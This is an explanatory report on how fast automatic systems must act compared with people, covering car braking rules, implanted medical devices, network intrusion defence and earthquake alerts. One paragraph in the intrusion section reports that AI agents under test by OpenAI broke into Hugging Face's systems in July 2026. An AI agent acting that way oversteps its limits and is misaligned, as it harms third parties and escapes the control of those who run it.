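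This trade-off is part of a dispute over NHTSA's 2024 rule for new cars and light trucks. National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* explains that the rule requires cars to be able to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 miles (100 kilometres) an hour and to detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness. NHTSA expects the rule to save at least 360 lives and prevent 24,000 injuries a year. The manufacturers' association sued to block it in January 2025. Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*, a translated Reuters report, quotes the association's warning that the rule would make cars brake unpredictably. The association has an interest in a weaker rule, but the difference between braking and steering times at 100 km/h partly supports its objection.

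On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the automatic emergency braking deadline for large manufacturers from September 2029 to September 2031. CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026) reports that the agency cited tests in which current systems performed poorly at high speeds and in low light, and that safety advocates called the delay unnecessary. FenderBender's *Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate Extended by Two Years* reports that small manufacturers would have until September 2032, though the extension in its headline is still only a proposal.

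Nearly all new American cars already have some form of AEB. *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026), from the insurer-funded research institute IIHS, reports that all 20 manufacturers in a voluntary scheme have now fitted it to nearly all their vehicles of up to 10,000 pounds (4.5 tonnes). The rule would mainly make these systems work at higher speeds and in the dark. The proposal leaves those requirements in place for now, but NHTSA has asked for comments on technical changes, and the manufacturers' lawsuit is pending.

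## Which medical devices are automatic because of speed?

Some implanted and wearable devices treat patients without a person approving each treatment. This can be because the treatment must be fast, because no qualified person is present, or because the device must make small corrections day and night for years, which people cannot keep up even if each correction is easy. The implanted defibrillator is automatic mainly because no qualified person is there to act, and the insulin pump mainly because the corrections never stop. Brain stimulators for epilepsy and Parkinson's disease can respond faster than any person, but there is little evidence so far that patients benefit from the speed.

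| Device | How fast the body changes | How fast the device acts | Who else could act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implanted defibrillator | Fainting in about 10 seconds, death within minutes | 10–20 seconds | Anyone nearby with a portable defibrillator |
| Automated insulin delivery | Minutes to hours | Adjusts every 5 minutes, but insulin acts over hours | The patient or a parent |
| Responsive stimulator for epilepsy | Seconds | Within moments of detection | Nobody |
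| Adaptive brain stimulator, slow mode | Hours, as medication wears off | 2.5–5 minutes | The patient, with a remote control |
| Adaptive brain stimulator, fast mode | Half a second or more | A quarter of a second | Nobody |

### The implanted defibrillator

In ventricular fibrillation, the heart's main pumping chambers quiver and stop moving blood. The patient faints within about 10 seconds. Each minute without a shock lowers the chance of survival by roughly 7 to 10 percentage points, or by 3 to 4 if someone gives chest compressions.

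An implantable cardioverter-defibrillator (ICD) sits under the skin, usually with a wire running into the heart, and measures the time between heartbeats. When enough beats come too close together, it charges a capacitor, which takes up to about 10 seconds. It then checks the rhythm again and gives a shock if the rhythm is still dangerous. The whole sequence usually takes 10 to 20 seconds.

A person with a portable defibrillator can also save many of these patients. Valenzuela and colleagues (2000) studied American casinos that had trained their security guards to use one. Among patients whose collapse someone saw, 74 per cent survived if they received a shock within three minutes, and 49 per cent if it came later. By the figures above, receiving the shock from a companion after 60 seconds, instead of from the ICD after 15, would lower the patient's chance of survival by about 5 to 8 percentage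 points. Waiting eight minutes for an ambulance, with no chest compressions, would lower it by 54 to 78 points.

The ICD therefore benefits a little from being faster than a person and far more from always being present. Treatment has to come within minutes, but most cardiac arrests happen at home, sometimes with nobody else awake, and no patient can have a trained companion at every moment for ten years.

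An ICD can also treat a rhythm that doesn't need it. Exercise or atrial fibrillation, a disorder of the heart's upper chambers, can raise the heart rate into the range that triggers the device. Even a correctly identified ventricular tachycardia, a fast rhythm in which the heart often still pumps some blood, may stop by itself. *Reducing inappropriate and unnecessary implantable cardioverter-defibrillator therapy* warns that shocks given in error are painful, can disturb the heart's rhythm and may increase the risk of death. Doctors long accepted these false activations because they thought only quick detection and treatment could prevent sudden death, according to *Outcomes Following Standardized Implantable Cardioverter-defibrillator Reprogramming*.

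### Making the defibrillator wait

Moss and colleagues tested that belief in MADIT-RIT, a trial published in 2012. They randomly assigned 1,500 patients who had weak hearts but had not yet had a dangerous rhythm to three ways of programming an ICD. Conventional programming treated any rate above 170 beats a minute almost at once. High-rate programming treated only rates of 200 or more, and delayed programming waited longer before treating, especially at the lower rates. Follow-up averaged 1.4 years.

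| | Conventional | High-rate | Delayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 514 | 500 | 486 |
| Wait at 170–199 beats a minute | 2.5 seconds | No treatment | 60 seconds |
| Wait at 200–249 beats a minute | 1 second | 2.5 seconds | 12 seconds |
| Wait at 250 beats a minute or more | 1 second | 2.5 seconds | 2.5 seconds |
| Patients with inappropriate therapy | 20% | 4% | 5% |
| Hazard ratio (95% confidence interval) | – | 0.21 (0.13–0.34) | 0.24 (0.15–0.40) |
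| Deaths | 34 (6.6%) | 16 (3.2%) | 21 (4.3%) |
| Hazard ratio (95% confidence interval) | – | 0.45 (0.24–0.85) | 0.56 (0.30–1.02) |

A hazard ratio of 0.21 means that, at any given time, patients with high-rate programming were about a fifth as likely as those with conventional programming to have their first inappropriate therapy. Therapy includes shocks and short bursts of rapid pacing, which can end a ventricular tachycardia painlessly. Most of the inappropriate therapy was pacing. The reduction was statistically significant in both groups (P < 0.001), and fainting did not become significantly more common.

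The evidence on deaths is weaker. Only 71 patients died, and the trial's main purpose was to measure inappropriate therapy. The reduction in deaths was statistically significant with high-rate programming (P = 0.01) but not with delayed programming (P = 0.06). The American College of Cardiology's *Multicenter Automatic Defibrillator Implantation Trial–Reduce Inappropriate Therapy* (2012) calls the results hypothesis-generating. Boston Scientific, which makes ICDs, paid for the trial.

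Nobody has firmly established why fewer patients died. Appropriate therapy also became less common, which the American College of Cardiology takes as a sign that many slower tachycardias stop without treatment. The College also raises the possibility that the pacing bursts themselves do harm. Ruwald, Schuger and colleagues looked for an explanation in *Mortality Reduction In Relation To ICD Programming In MADIT-RIT*, which examined factors linked to death among the trial's patients.

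Other trials support the longer wait, though not necessarily the effect on deaths. In the PREPARE study, 9 per cent of patients with less aggressive programming had a shock in the first year, compared with 17 per cent of patients from earlier studies. *Wearing Protection or Wearing Assumptions* notes that fainting from abnormal rhythms did not increase. *Optimal Strategies to Reduce Inappropriate Implantable Cardioverter-defibrillator Shocks* describes ADVANCE III, a randomised trial that compared devices that needed 18 fast beats out of 24 with devices that needed 30 out of 40. At 200 beats a minute, the stricter rule takes at least 9 seconds instead of 5.4. The longer wait reduced inappropriate shocks without making fainting more likely.

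According to Stuart in *AHA*, Cleveland Clinic cardiologist Bruce Wilkoff concluded that doctors should favour "waiting for certainty of detection before implementing therapy". He accepted that devices would then miss some important rhythms. These trials also make it harder to count the lives that ICDs save. A patient whose tachycardia an ICD ends might have recovered anyway, unlike a pilot whom Auto GCAS pulls out of a dive.

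Even the longer waits are too short for a remote doctor, who could hardly open a recording in 12 seconds. But the patient is always present. A wearable defibrillator, which some patients use for a few weeks or months, sounds an alarm and withholds its shock while the patient presses a pair of buttons. *Reducing inappropriate and unnecessary implantable cardioverter-defibrillator therapy* proposes involving ICD patients through a phone app. Any such system has to deliver the shock if the patient doesn't respond, because the patients who most need it have fainted.

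### Automated insulin delivery

People with type 1 diabetes make almost no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose. An automated insulin delivery system has a glucose sensor under the skin, a pump, and an algorithm that adjusts the dose. A sensor that takes a reading every five minutes produces 288 a day. A person who spent 30 seconds on each reading would spend 2.4 hours a day on the task, at five-minute intervals day and night.

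Even rapid-acting insulin takes about 15 minutes to start lowering glucose, works most strongly after one to two hours and continues for three to five. If a controller kept adding insulin because glucose was still high, the doses would all be working together two hours later and glucose would fall far too low. The algorithm therefore tracks the insulin that has yet to act and often does nothing.

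At meals, a person can act before the machine, because the patient knows about the food before the sensor can detect its effect. Glucose from food usually enters the blood faster than injected insulin can clear it, so most systems still rely on the patient to announce a meal and take insulin before eating.

An alert patient can also correct low glucose faster than the pump can. Glucose that is at 5.5 millimoles per litre and falling by 0.1 every minute reaches 3.9, the usual lower limit, in 16 minutes. The pump can stop delivering insulin, but the insulin already in the body keeps working. Sugar tablets take effect in about 15 minutes. A sleeping patient has to wake up to eat them, so the pump's early reduction in insulin is more useful at night.

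Trials measure time in range, the share of the day that glucose stays between 3.9 and 10 millimoles per litre. *Automated Insulin Delivery Systems and Glucose Management in Children and Adolescents* pooled ten randomised trials with 786 participants and found that automation increased time in range by 11.5 percentage points, or about 2.8 hours a day. The gain was 19.7 points at night and 8.5 during the day. If night lasts eight hours, it accounts for more than half of the extra time in range.

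That pattern fits a device that takes over while the family is asleep, but it may also arise because nobody eats at night, which makes glucose easier to control. But *Daytime and nighttime glycemic control with control-IQ technology vs. standard therapy* pooled seven trials of a single system and found a similar overall gain, 11.75 points, with little difference between day and night.

*Efficacy of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems in Pediatric Type 1 Diabetes* summarises a trial by Wadwa and colleagues (2023) that tested the same system in 102 children aged two to five, who depend on adults for every dose. After 13 weeks, time in range had risen from 56.7 to 69.3 per cent with automation and from 54.9 to 55.9 per cent with standard care.

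*Comparison of the night-time effectiveness in achieving glycemic targets in adults* shows how slowly automated glucose control works. With three automated systems, average time in range rose from 53 per cent in the first hour after midnight to 87 per cent between six and seven in the morning. Some of that rise may be dinner wearing off, since there was no comparison group without an automated system. But a correction that takes hours doesn't need to start quickly, though it does need a device or a person who is awake to keep making it.

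Surgical patients normally have nurses nearby, so they help show whether automated insulin delivery is useful because glucose needs constant attention or because no caregiver is present. *Efficacy and Safety of Open-Source Hybrid Closed-Loop Automated Insulin Delivery* compared 22 surgical patients on an automated system with 23 others. During the day, glucose was in range 73.2 per cent of the time in the automated group and 55.3 per cent in the other group. The night-time gain of 11.9 points was less certain, with a confidence interval from −1.7 to 23.1. The trial was small, but it suggests that having qualified staff nearby is not enough if they can't attend to one patient's glucose every few minutes.

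Automation also saves effort. *Automated Insulin Delivery for Patients with Type 2 Diabetes* describes a trial of 26 adults with type 2 diabetes on dialysis, in which a fully automated system raised the share of time that glucose stayed in the target range from 37.7 to 52.8 per cent. Most participants said they spent less time managing their diabetes. One participant had a dangerously low glucose level during the automated period, while the algorithm was not running.

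### Stopping seizures, or changing the brain

A responsive neurostimulator is designed to act quickly. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved one such device, NeuroPace's RNS System, in 2013 for adults whose seizures start in one or two known places in the brain and continue despite medication. A surgeon fits the stimulator into the skull and puts electrodes where the seizures start. The device continuously monitors the brain's electrical activity and sends a short burst of pulses when it detects a pattern the doctor has linked to seizures.

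*Advances in epilepsy surgery* describes three methods for detecting seizures. "Line length" adds up the changes between successive signal samples, so it rises when the waves become faster or larger. An area measure tracks the size of the waves, and a third method counts waves above a set height and duration. Doctors combine and adjust these methods for each patient. A person watching the signal might need a second or two to recognise the pattern and press a button, and a seizure could spread in that time.

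Part of the evidence for acting early comes from experiments on cats. *Emerging Trends in Neuromodulation for Treatment of Drug-Resistant Epilepsy* describes how stimulation in response to epileptic activity stopped it better than continuous stimulation did, and worked better the sooner it came after detection.

The main human trial randomly assigned 191 patients with implants to have stimulation switched on or left off for 12 weeks, without telling them which. At first, seizures fell by 34.2 per cent with stimulation and by 25.2 per cent without it, which *Advances in epilepsy surgery* attributes to an effect of implantation. Over the whole 12 weeks, they fell by 37.9 per cent with stimulation and 17.3 per cent without it.

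The benefit then kept growing for years. *Stimulation and Neuromodulation in the Treatment of Epilepsy* gives a 44 per cent reduction in seizures after one year, and *Effects of central nervous system electrical stimulation on non-neuronal cells* cites a median reduction of 75 per cent in a nine-year study. If the device worked only by interrupting seizures, most of the benefit should have appeared once doctors found the right settings. Some of the later improvement may have other causes, because doctors kept adjusting settings and medication, and patients who did badly were more likely to leave. There was also no longer an untreated group for comparison.

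Kokkinos and colleagues (2019) looked for the mechanism in recordings from patients' implants. They separated direct effects, in which a seizure pattern changed or stopped right after a burst of pulses, from indirect effects, in which seizure patterns became shorter, weaker or more broken up without a burst just beforehand. Only the indirect effects were associated with better seizure control. The study was small and used existing records, so it cannot prove that slow changes in the brain caused the improvement.

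Later studies support the same conclusion. Khambhati and colleagues (2021) found that patients who improved most also showed lasting changes in how activity in different parts of the brain was related. Anderson and colleagues (2024) found better results in patients who received more of their stimulation during periods with less epileptic activity. If the device worked mainly by stopping seizures at the last moment, one would expect the opposite. Both findings are correlations, and milder epilepsy could produce both quiet periods and good results.

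The most useful comparison is with a different implant, which stimulates the anterior thalamus, a relay deep in the brain, on a fixed timer without detecting anything. In the main trial of that treatment, seizures fell by a median of 41 per cent after one year and 75 per cent after seven. This shows that a slowly growing benefit does not require a fast response, though not that the two treatments are equally good, because the patients differed. A trial could measure how much the response itself contributes by giving some patients prompt bursts and others the same number at random times. For now, the most likely explanation is that responsive stimulation interrupts some seizures, but much of its benefit comes from repeating the stimulation for years.

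### Adaptive stimulation for Parkinson's disease

Deep brain stimulation treats Parkinson's disease with a steady train of electrical pulses, usually at a strength a doctor sets. Adaptive versions change the strength as brain activity changes. Most follow beta activity, a rhythm of 13 to 30 cycles a second that tends to get stronger when movement becomes slow and stiff.

These devices have only recently reached ordinary clinics in Europe and the United States. Medtronic (2025) announced European and British approval of its system in January 2025 and says FDA approval followed in February. In July 2026, the Italian company Newronika (2026) announced European approval of the latest version of its system. The Newronika device is still experimental in the United States, and the ADVENT trial is meant to support an application for approval there.

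Medtronic's main trial, ADAPT-PD, tested a fast and a slow mode, and *Sensing data and methodology from the Adaptive DBS Algorithm for Personalized Therapy* (Stanslaski, Summers and colleagues, 2024) explains the reasoning behind them. The fast mode moves between a lower and an upper stimulation strength in 250 milliseconds, to shorten long bursts of beta activity. The slow mode takes 2.5 minutes to increase the strength and 5 minutes to reduce it, to follow the gradual effect of medication. The slow mode keeps the strength constant while beta activity stays between two thresholds.

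The trial did not show that patients did better in the fast mode, as they should have if speed were the main advantage. Each patient who could tolerate both modes spent 30 days in each without knowing which was active. The trial counted a mode as successful for a patient if daily time with good symptom control and no troublesome involuntary movements was less than two hours shorter than with continuous stimulation. *Long-Term Personalized Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson Disease* (2025) reports that 91 per cent of patients met this goal in the slow mode and 79 per cent in the fast mode. The difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.51), and with only 40 and 35 patients in the two modes, the trial could easily have missed a modest advantage for either.

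The fast mode also had no clear advantage in individual patients' results. *Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation for Parkinson's Disease* (Koeglsperger, Scherer and colleagues, 2026) reports that 22 patients had more good time in the slow mode than with continuous stimulation and 13 had less. In the fast mode, 13 had more and 16 had less. Of 27 patients, 17 preferred the slow mode.

The trial is weak evidence that either mode beats continuous stimulation. Patients knew when they had switched to adaptive treatment, and the researchers chose the two-hour limit after the trial had begun. The analysis excluded about a third of the 68 people enrolled because they could not tolerate the treatment or lacked a usable brain signal. Koeglsperger and colleagues conclude that nobody has clearly shown adaptive stimulation to be superior, although some patients benefit. *Chronic adaptive deep brain stimulation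 for Parkinson's disease* reports on eight patients who also knew which treatment they were getting. Overall well-being improved significantly in three, and six chose to stay on the slow mode.

A fast response also has drawbacks. Patients may feel tingling when the stimulation strength changes quickly, and electrical signals from the heart or from movement can look like beta activity and trigger a false adjustment. The slow mode waits for 1.2 to 2 seconds of consistent signal before it reacts, partly to avoid false adjustments.

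A patient with a remote control could adjust the settings as quickly as the slow mode does. Koeglsperger and colleagues cite studies in which patients reliably guided the settings by rating how they felt. But a patient would have to do this all day, and could not do it while asleep. The slow mode, like an insulin pump, is automatic because it has to keep making adjustments day and night.

Walking may be the exception, because a step takes about half a second, which is too short for a patient or doctor to adjust stimulation. HealthDay's *Personalized Brain Implant Provides Step-By-Step Walking Boost For Parkinson's Patients* (2026) describes a study in which an implant recognised the brain signals for left and right steps and changed its stimulation in time with them. The five participants walked more evenly in the laboratory and had a lower risk of falling in daily life. *Beta burst-driven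 adaptive deep brain stimulation for gait impairment* reports an earlier test on seven patients, in which another fast method reduced freezing, the sudden feeling that the feet are stuck to the floor, but only about as well as continuous stimulation did. It will take larger trials to show whether patients need such precise timing.

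## How fast must a defender respond to a network intrusion?

Criminals who break into one computer on a company's network take about half an hour, on average, to reach a second one. The company typically takes two weeks to discover them. If its staff notice the break-in straight away, they can often stop it by hand. Only software can respond in time to the few worms and traffic floods that do their damage within seconds or minutes. But security software that changes millions of machines at once can do more harm than most attackers.

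### From entry to discovery

An intrusion usually begins when an attacker gets into one machine or account, for example with a stolen password. The attacker then moves to other machines, looking for valuable data or an administrator's account, and finally steals the data, or encrypts it and demands a ransom. The victim may discover the intrusion at any point, sometimes only when the ransom note appears.

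Breakout time is the time an intruder takes to get from entry to a second machine. CrowdStrike (2026), an American security company, puts the average for criminal intrusions in 2025 at 29 minutes. It calls this a 65 per cent increase in speed, which implies an average of about 48 minutes in 2024. Dwell time is the time from entry to discovery. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) gives dwell-time figures from Mandiant, a Google-owned firm that investigates break-ins.

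| Event | Time after entry | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Spread to a second machine, fastest case | 27 seconds | CrowdStrike |
| Start of data theft, one fast case | Under 4 minutes | CrowdStrike |
| Spread to a second machine, average | 29 minutes | CrowdStrike |
| Discovery, median | 14 days | Kutscher |
| Discovery of spies and of North Koreans in IT jobs, median | 122 days | Kutscher |

CrowdStrike counts only its own cases, and it sells automated protection, so reporting short breakout times helps its sales. Mandiant is independent of CrowdStrike but also sells security services. Clients tend to call Mandiant after an attacker has got past their defences, so its cases probably include few intrusions stopped in the first hour. Neither firm can count undiscovered intrusions, so true dwell times are longer than reported.

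Many breakouts are also faster than the 29-minute average. If breakout times follow a log-normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 in the natural logarithm (a value made up for illustration), the median is about 18 minutes, and more than a quarter of attackers spread within 10 minutes.

Suppose the first usable alarm comes 5 minutes after entry, and the command to isolate the machine takes 1 minute to work. In an average case, that leaves 23 minutes, which is enough for an analyst on duty to examine the alarm and isolate the machine. But the hypothetical night-time approval chain described earlier, in which a technician needed a manager's consent, also took 23 minutes, so an analyst who had to go through it would have no time left to examine the alarm. In the fastest case, the attacker would have reached the second machine before the alarm came.

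Missing this deadline is less final than pulling a fighter out of a dive too late. An analyst who isolates four machines after an hour may still prevent the encryption of four hundred. But the delay makes the job harder, because someone has to find every machine the attacker has reached.

Some criminal groups specialise in breaking into networks and then pass their access to others, who may use it for ransomware. Mandiant also measured the time before this hand-off. According to Kutscher, the median fell from more than 8 hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. The first group now often installs the second group's tools as part of the initial infection, so nobody has to react within those 22 seconds. A routine malware alarm can therefore no longer wait until morning, and Kutscher advises treating such alarms as urgent.

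### The Slammer worm

A worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine without a person directing it. The Slammer worm began spreading through a flaw in Microsoft's database software shortly before 05:30 UTC on 25 January 2003. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports a measured doubling time of 8.5 seconds.

Each infected machine sent copies of the worm to random Internet addresses. While most vulnerable machines were still uninfected, the number of infected ones therefore grew at a rate of

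growth rate = s · N / 2³²

where s is the number of copies each machine sent per second, N the number of vulnerable machines, and 2³² the number of possible addresses. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003), in *Inside the Slammer Worm*, estimate that s was about 4,000 early on and that the worm infected at least 75,000 machines. Those figures give a growth rate of 7 per cent a second and a doubling time of 9.9 seconds, close to the measured one. The remaining difference would disappear if about 87,500 machines were vulnerable.

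At the measured rate, a worm that started on one machine would be on about 130 after one minute and 14,000 after two. A defender who took two minutes instead of one would face a hundred times as many infected machines. In reality, Slammer slowed after about three minutes because its own traffic had filled the available network connections, but it still infected more than 90 per cent of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. The overload disabled cash machines, led to cancelled flights and disrupted an emergency call centre near Seattle.

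Within an hour, many network operators had blocked the type of traffic that carried Slammer. Moore and colleagues point out that this relieved the congestion but came too late to prevent infections, and they conclude that defences against such worms have to be automatic. An earlier worm, Code Red, left defenders much more time because the number of infected machines doubled only every 37 minutes. At that rate, it would have needed about 11 hours to spread from one machine to the 359,000 it infected in July 2001. Slammer was faster because it fitted into a single 404-byte packet and, unlike Code Red, did not have to wait for each target to answer before sending itself.

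Slammer's victims also had months to act before the attack, because Microsoft had released a fix for the flaw in 2002. Machines with the fix needed no response.

### Traffic floods

In a distributed denial-of-service attack, many machines send traffic to one target until it can no longer serve its customers. *AISURU/Kimwolf Botnet Launches Record-Setting 31.4 Tbps DDoS Attack* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes a record attack in November 2025 that reached 31.4 terabits a second and lasted 35 seconds. The network company Cloudflare stopped it automatically. An earlier record attack, which reached 11.5 terabits a second, also lasted about 35 seconds, according to PC Gamer.

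Cloudflare (2026), which sells protection against floods, reports that 90.6 per cent of the floods it stopped in the first half of 2026 ended in under ten minutes. It argues that people have no practical chance to intervene, whether a flood lasts half a minute or ten. This is clearly right for half a minute, but in ten minutes an analyst who was watching could switch on a prepared filter. The stronger reason to automate the response to longer floods is the number of floods. Cloudflare stopped about 8,200 an hour in the third quarter. If each needed two minutes of someone's attention, about 270 people would have to be working at any moment.

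The security company Netscout found far fewer very short attacks. Help Net Security's *DDoS attacks can knock services offline before links reach capacity* (2026) reports that only 3.1 per cent of the attacks Netscout observed in the first half of 2026 lasted a minute or less, although this share had roughly doubled since late 2023. Some floods leave plenty of time to respond, such as one in August that lasted 49.7 hours (Cloudflare, 2026).

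A 35-second flood ends by itself, so a fast response helps mainly by preventing the after-effects. Overloaded routers and applications can take hours or days to recover fully, according to Cloudflare. Police action is much slower, but it may make very large floods rarer. Floods above one terabit a second fell from 805 in the second quarter of 2026 to 251 in the third, and Cloudflare suggests that police action against four networks of hijacked devices may be the reason. This is uncertain because the police acted early in the year and the number of such floods then rose sixfold before it fell.

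### What a wrong response costs

Some responses are fairly harmless if mistaken and easy to reverse, while others are neither. The times and costs in the table are rough judgements.

| Response | Speed needed | Cost of an error | Time to reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop suspicious traffic | Seconds in a short flood | Some customers cannot connect | Seconds to minutes |
| Isolate one machine | Minutes, occasionally seconds | One person stops working, or one service stops | Minutes |
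| Disable an account | Minutes, occasionally seconds | One person or program loses access to everything | Minutes to hours |
| Change software on every machine | Hours to days | Every machine may fail together | Days, if repair is manual |

Dropping traffic does more harm when legitimate traffic looks like the attack. Slammer used a network port that few important services needed, so blocking it did almost no harm. Moore and colleagues note that if the worm had used the port for web pages, blocking that port could have done more damage than the worm. Floods that spread their traffic over many addresses cause a similar problem, because a filter broad enough to stop them can also disrupt ordinary customers.

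Isolating a machine cuts it off from the network, usually except for a connection to the security team. Suppose that isolating a laptop by mistake costs £200 in lost work, and that failing to isolate one that an attacker controls costs £200,000. Isolation is worthwhile if the chance of a real intrusion is above 0.1 per cent. For a server that would cost £50,000 to isolate by mistake, the chance must be above 20 per cent. These thresholds assume that nobody would otherwise have stopped the attacker in time. If an analyst would have done so in half of all cases, automatic isolation prevents half as much loss, and the thresholds rise to about 0.2 and 33 per cent.

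Accounts are harder to judge. CrowdStrike (2026) reports that 82 per cent of its detections in 2025 involved no malicious software, because attackers used valid passwords and approved connections. A defensive program must then distinguish a thief's unusual login from that of an employee on a business trip. If it wrongly disables one account in every 10,000 logins, a company with 20,000 employees who each log in twice a day will lock out four of them daily. That may be tolerable for office staff, but it is much less so for an administrator who is needed to fight the attack, and attackers want administrators' accounts most. An attacker who knows the rule can also trigger it to lock people out.

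Defenders rarely have to change software on every machine within minutes. According to Kutscher, the first attacks on a flaw come, on average, about seven days before a fix is released. Installing the fix within an hour instead of a day doesn't help the companies that attackers have already entered. It does protect others, though even an hour would be too long against a worm like Slammer. However, a mistake in the fix would also reach every machine.

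### CrowdStrike's faulty update

CrowdStrike made such a mistake on 19 July 2024. Its Falcon sensor, which monitors computers for signs of attack, runs deep inside Windows from early in start-up, so an error in it can stop the whole machine. CrowdStrike releases new versions of the sensor first to its staff, then to early adopters and finally to everyone else. Customers can choose to stay one or two versions behind.

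The company also sends out smaller files, called Rapid Response Content, that describe attack techniques for the sensor to look for. It designed these files to keep up with new threats. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) shows that they skipped the staged release and went to every eligible machine that was online. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage* reports that the files also did not go through the same tests and reviews as software updates.

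CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a file that required the sensor to check 21 pieces of information about an event, when the sensor's code supplied only 20. Earlier files had accepted any value for the twenty-first, so the sensor had never needed to read it. The program that checked new files treated all 21 as present and approved the file. When the sensor tried to read the missing one, Windows crashed.

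CrowdStrike released the faulty file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27, 78 minutes later. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million Windows machines had crashed, less than 1 per cent of those in use. Many crashed again each time they started, before they could download the corrected file. Someone had to start each of these machines in a special mode and delete the faulty file by hand, which also required a recovery key if the disk was encrypted. If every crashed machine needed a 15-minute repair, the work took about two million hours.

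Many machines were running again within hours, and by 29 July the number of Windows sensors online was about 99 per cent of its level before the update, according to CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024). That number normally varies by about 1 per cent from week to week, so recovery may have been complete. But it includes sensors on machines that never crashed, so it doesn't show exactly how many of the failed machines still needed repair.

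The file was meant to collect information about possible new attack techniques, and it did not need to arrive within minutes. CrowdStrike does not describe any attack in progress that the file had to stop. The company sent it by the fast route because that was how it sent this type of file.

CrowdStrike now releases these files in stages, starting with a small test group, and collects data on how the machines behave before moving to a larger group. It can withdraw the file at any stage, and customers can choose where and when to install it. If the first group had contained 1 per cent of the machines and CrowdStrike had waited two hours before expanding the release, about 85,000 machines would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. Half an hour might have been too short, because the company took 78 minutes to withdraw the file, although it would presumably watch a test group more closely.

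Because of the wait, 99 per cent of machines get the new protection two hours later. This matters only to customers who are attacked with the new technique during that time. Two hours would be far too long against another Slammer, which is a reason to keep a faster route for emergencies, but not a reason to use it for routine files.

### Automatic containment or earlier notice?

Supporters of automatic containment can point out that attackers may choose to strike at night or on a holiday. A company that cannot afford analysts around the clock can let software isolate a laptop at 3 a.m. and have someone review the decision in the morning. Even a company with analysts on duty may have too many alarms for them to reach the right one within 29 minutes. Isolating a single laptop causes little disruption and is easy to undo, so the software can be worth having even if it is often wrong.

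The main objection is that most of the delay comes before anyone notices the attacker, and software cannot respond to an intrusion that has not been detected. The median dwell time of 14 days is about 700 times the average breakout time. If a company needs an hour to contain an intrusion discovered after 14 days, cutting that hour to a second shortens the intrusion by 0.3 per cent. In 48 per cent of Mandiant's cases, the victim first learned of the intrusion from someone outside the organisation. Mandiant (2026) attributes the rise in dwell time largely to attackers who hide for long periods, often in routers and other devices at the edge of a network that standard security software does not monitor. Some stayed for nearly 400 days. Many companies delete their logs after 90 days, so they could no longer find out how those attackers got in.

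That comparison is a little unfair to automation, because the 14-day median mixes spies who want to stay hidden with criminals who want to be paid soon. It also says nothing about intrusions that someone contained before they became a case for Mandiant. Speed and detection are better seen as two factors that multiply:

share contained = share noticed in time × share of those contained in time

Suppose a company notices 40 per cent of intrusions before they spread and its analysts contain half of those in time, so it stops 20 per cent of all intrusions. Automatic containment that never fails would raise this to 40 per cent. Noticing twice as many intrusions would do the same if analysts still contained half of them in time, and doing both would raise it to 80 per cent. A company that already notices most intrusions therefore gains most from faster containment. Companies that notice few should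 improve their monitoring first, and this usually applies to the companies in Mandiant's cases.

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents, programs that choose and carry out actions by themselves, when they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* dates the attack to 11 July and reports that Hugging Face ended it two days after detecting it. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, writes that OpenAI began investigating its side of the incident on 19 July and connected it to the Hugging Face breach a day later. OpenAI announced the connection on 21 July, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

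Automatic isolation at the first alarm could have saved Hugging Face up to two days. But people can respond in much less than two days, so human reaction time did not cause the delay. OpenAI could have stopped the agents at their source, but it began investigating eight days after the attack started, when the attack was already over. If OpenAI had noticed on the first day, Hugging Face might have had much less to contain. Judging by the dates alone, earlier notice at OpenAI would have mattered more than a faster reaction at Hugging Face. That would change if the agents did most of the damage in their first few minutes, which can't be determined from the dates. The five days between disclosure and attribution did not prolong the attack, but Hugging Face spent most of them not knowing whether the attacker would come back.

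## When does reaction speed save lives in a disaster?

An earthquake alert has to go out within seconds, so only an automatic system can send one in time. Floods and wildfires usually allow minutes or hours. In three recent disasters in Spain, California and Texas, warnings still came hours after the first usable signs of danger. Much of the delay arose because the people with authority to warn did not receive the information or were asleep.

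### Seconds before the shaking

An earthquake sends out fast P waves, which usually do little damage, and slower S waves, which cause most of the strong shaking. An early warning system detects the P waves near the source and sends an alert electronically, far faster than the S waves travel. The warning time is

warning = D/vS − d/vP − p

where D is the distance from the source to the people warned, d the distance from the source to the sensor, vS and vP the speeds of the two waves, and p the time needed to process and send the alert.

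Suppose P waves travel at 6 kilometres a second and S waves at 3.5. A sensor 20 kilometres from the source detects the earthquake after 3.3 seconds. If processing and sending take 5 seconds, the alert arrives 8.3 seconds after the earthquake begins. The S waves take 28.6 seconds to reach a city 100 kilometres from the source, so the city gets about 20 seconds of warning. A town 20 kilometres from the source gets no warning, because the S waves reach it after 5.7 seconds.

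In this example, no one within 29 kilometres of the source gets a warning. A 10-second approval by an operator would widen that radius to 64 kilometres and halve the city's warning time. A one-minute approval would widen it to 239 kilometres, and few earthquakes do serious damage that far away.

Twenty seconds of earthquake warning is enough for people to get under a table, or for a lift to stop at the next floor and open its doors. But the places that shake hardest tend to get the least warning. A very large earthquake takes a minute or more to finish rupturing, and its first seconds do not reliably show how big it will become. Minson and colleagues (2018) calculated how much warning an ideal system with no processing delay could give. People who act on a forecast of weak shaking would get longer and more dependable warnings than people who wait for a forecast of strong shaking, but they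 would often take cover unnecessarily.

### Stopping a train

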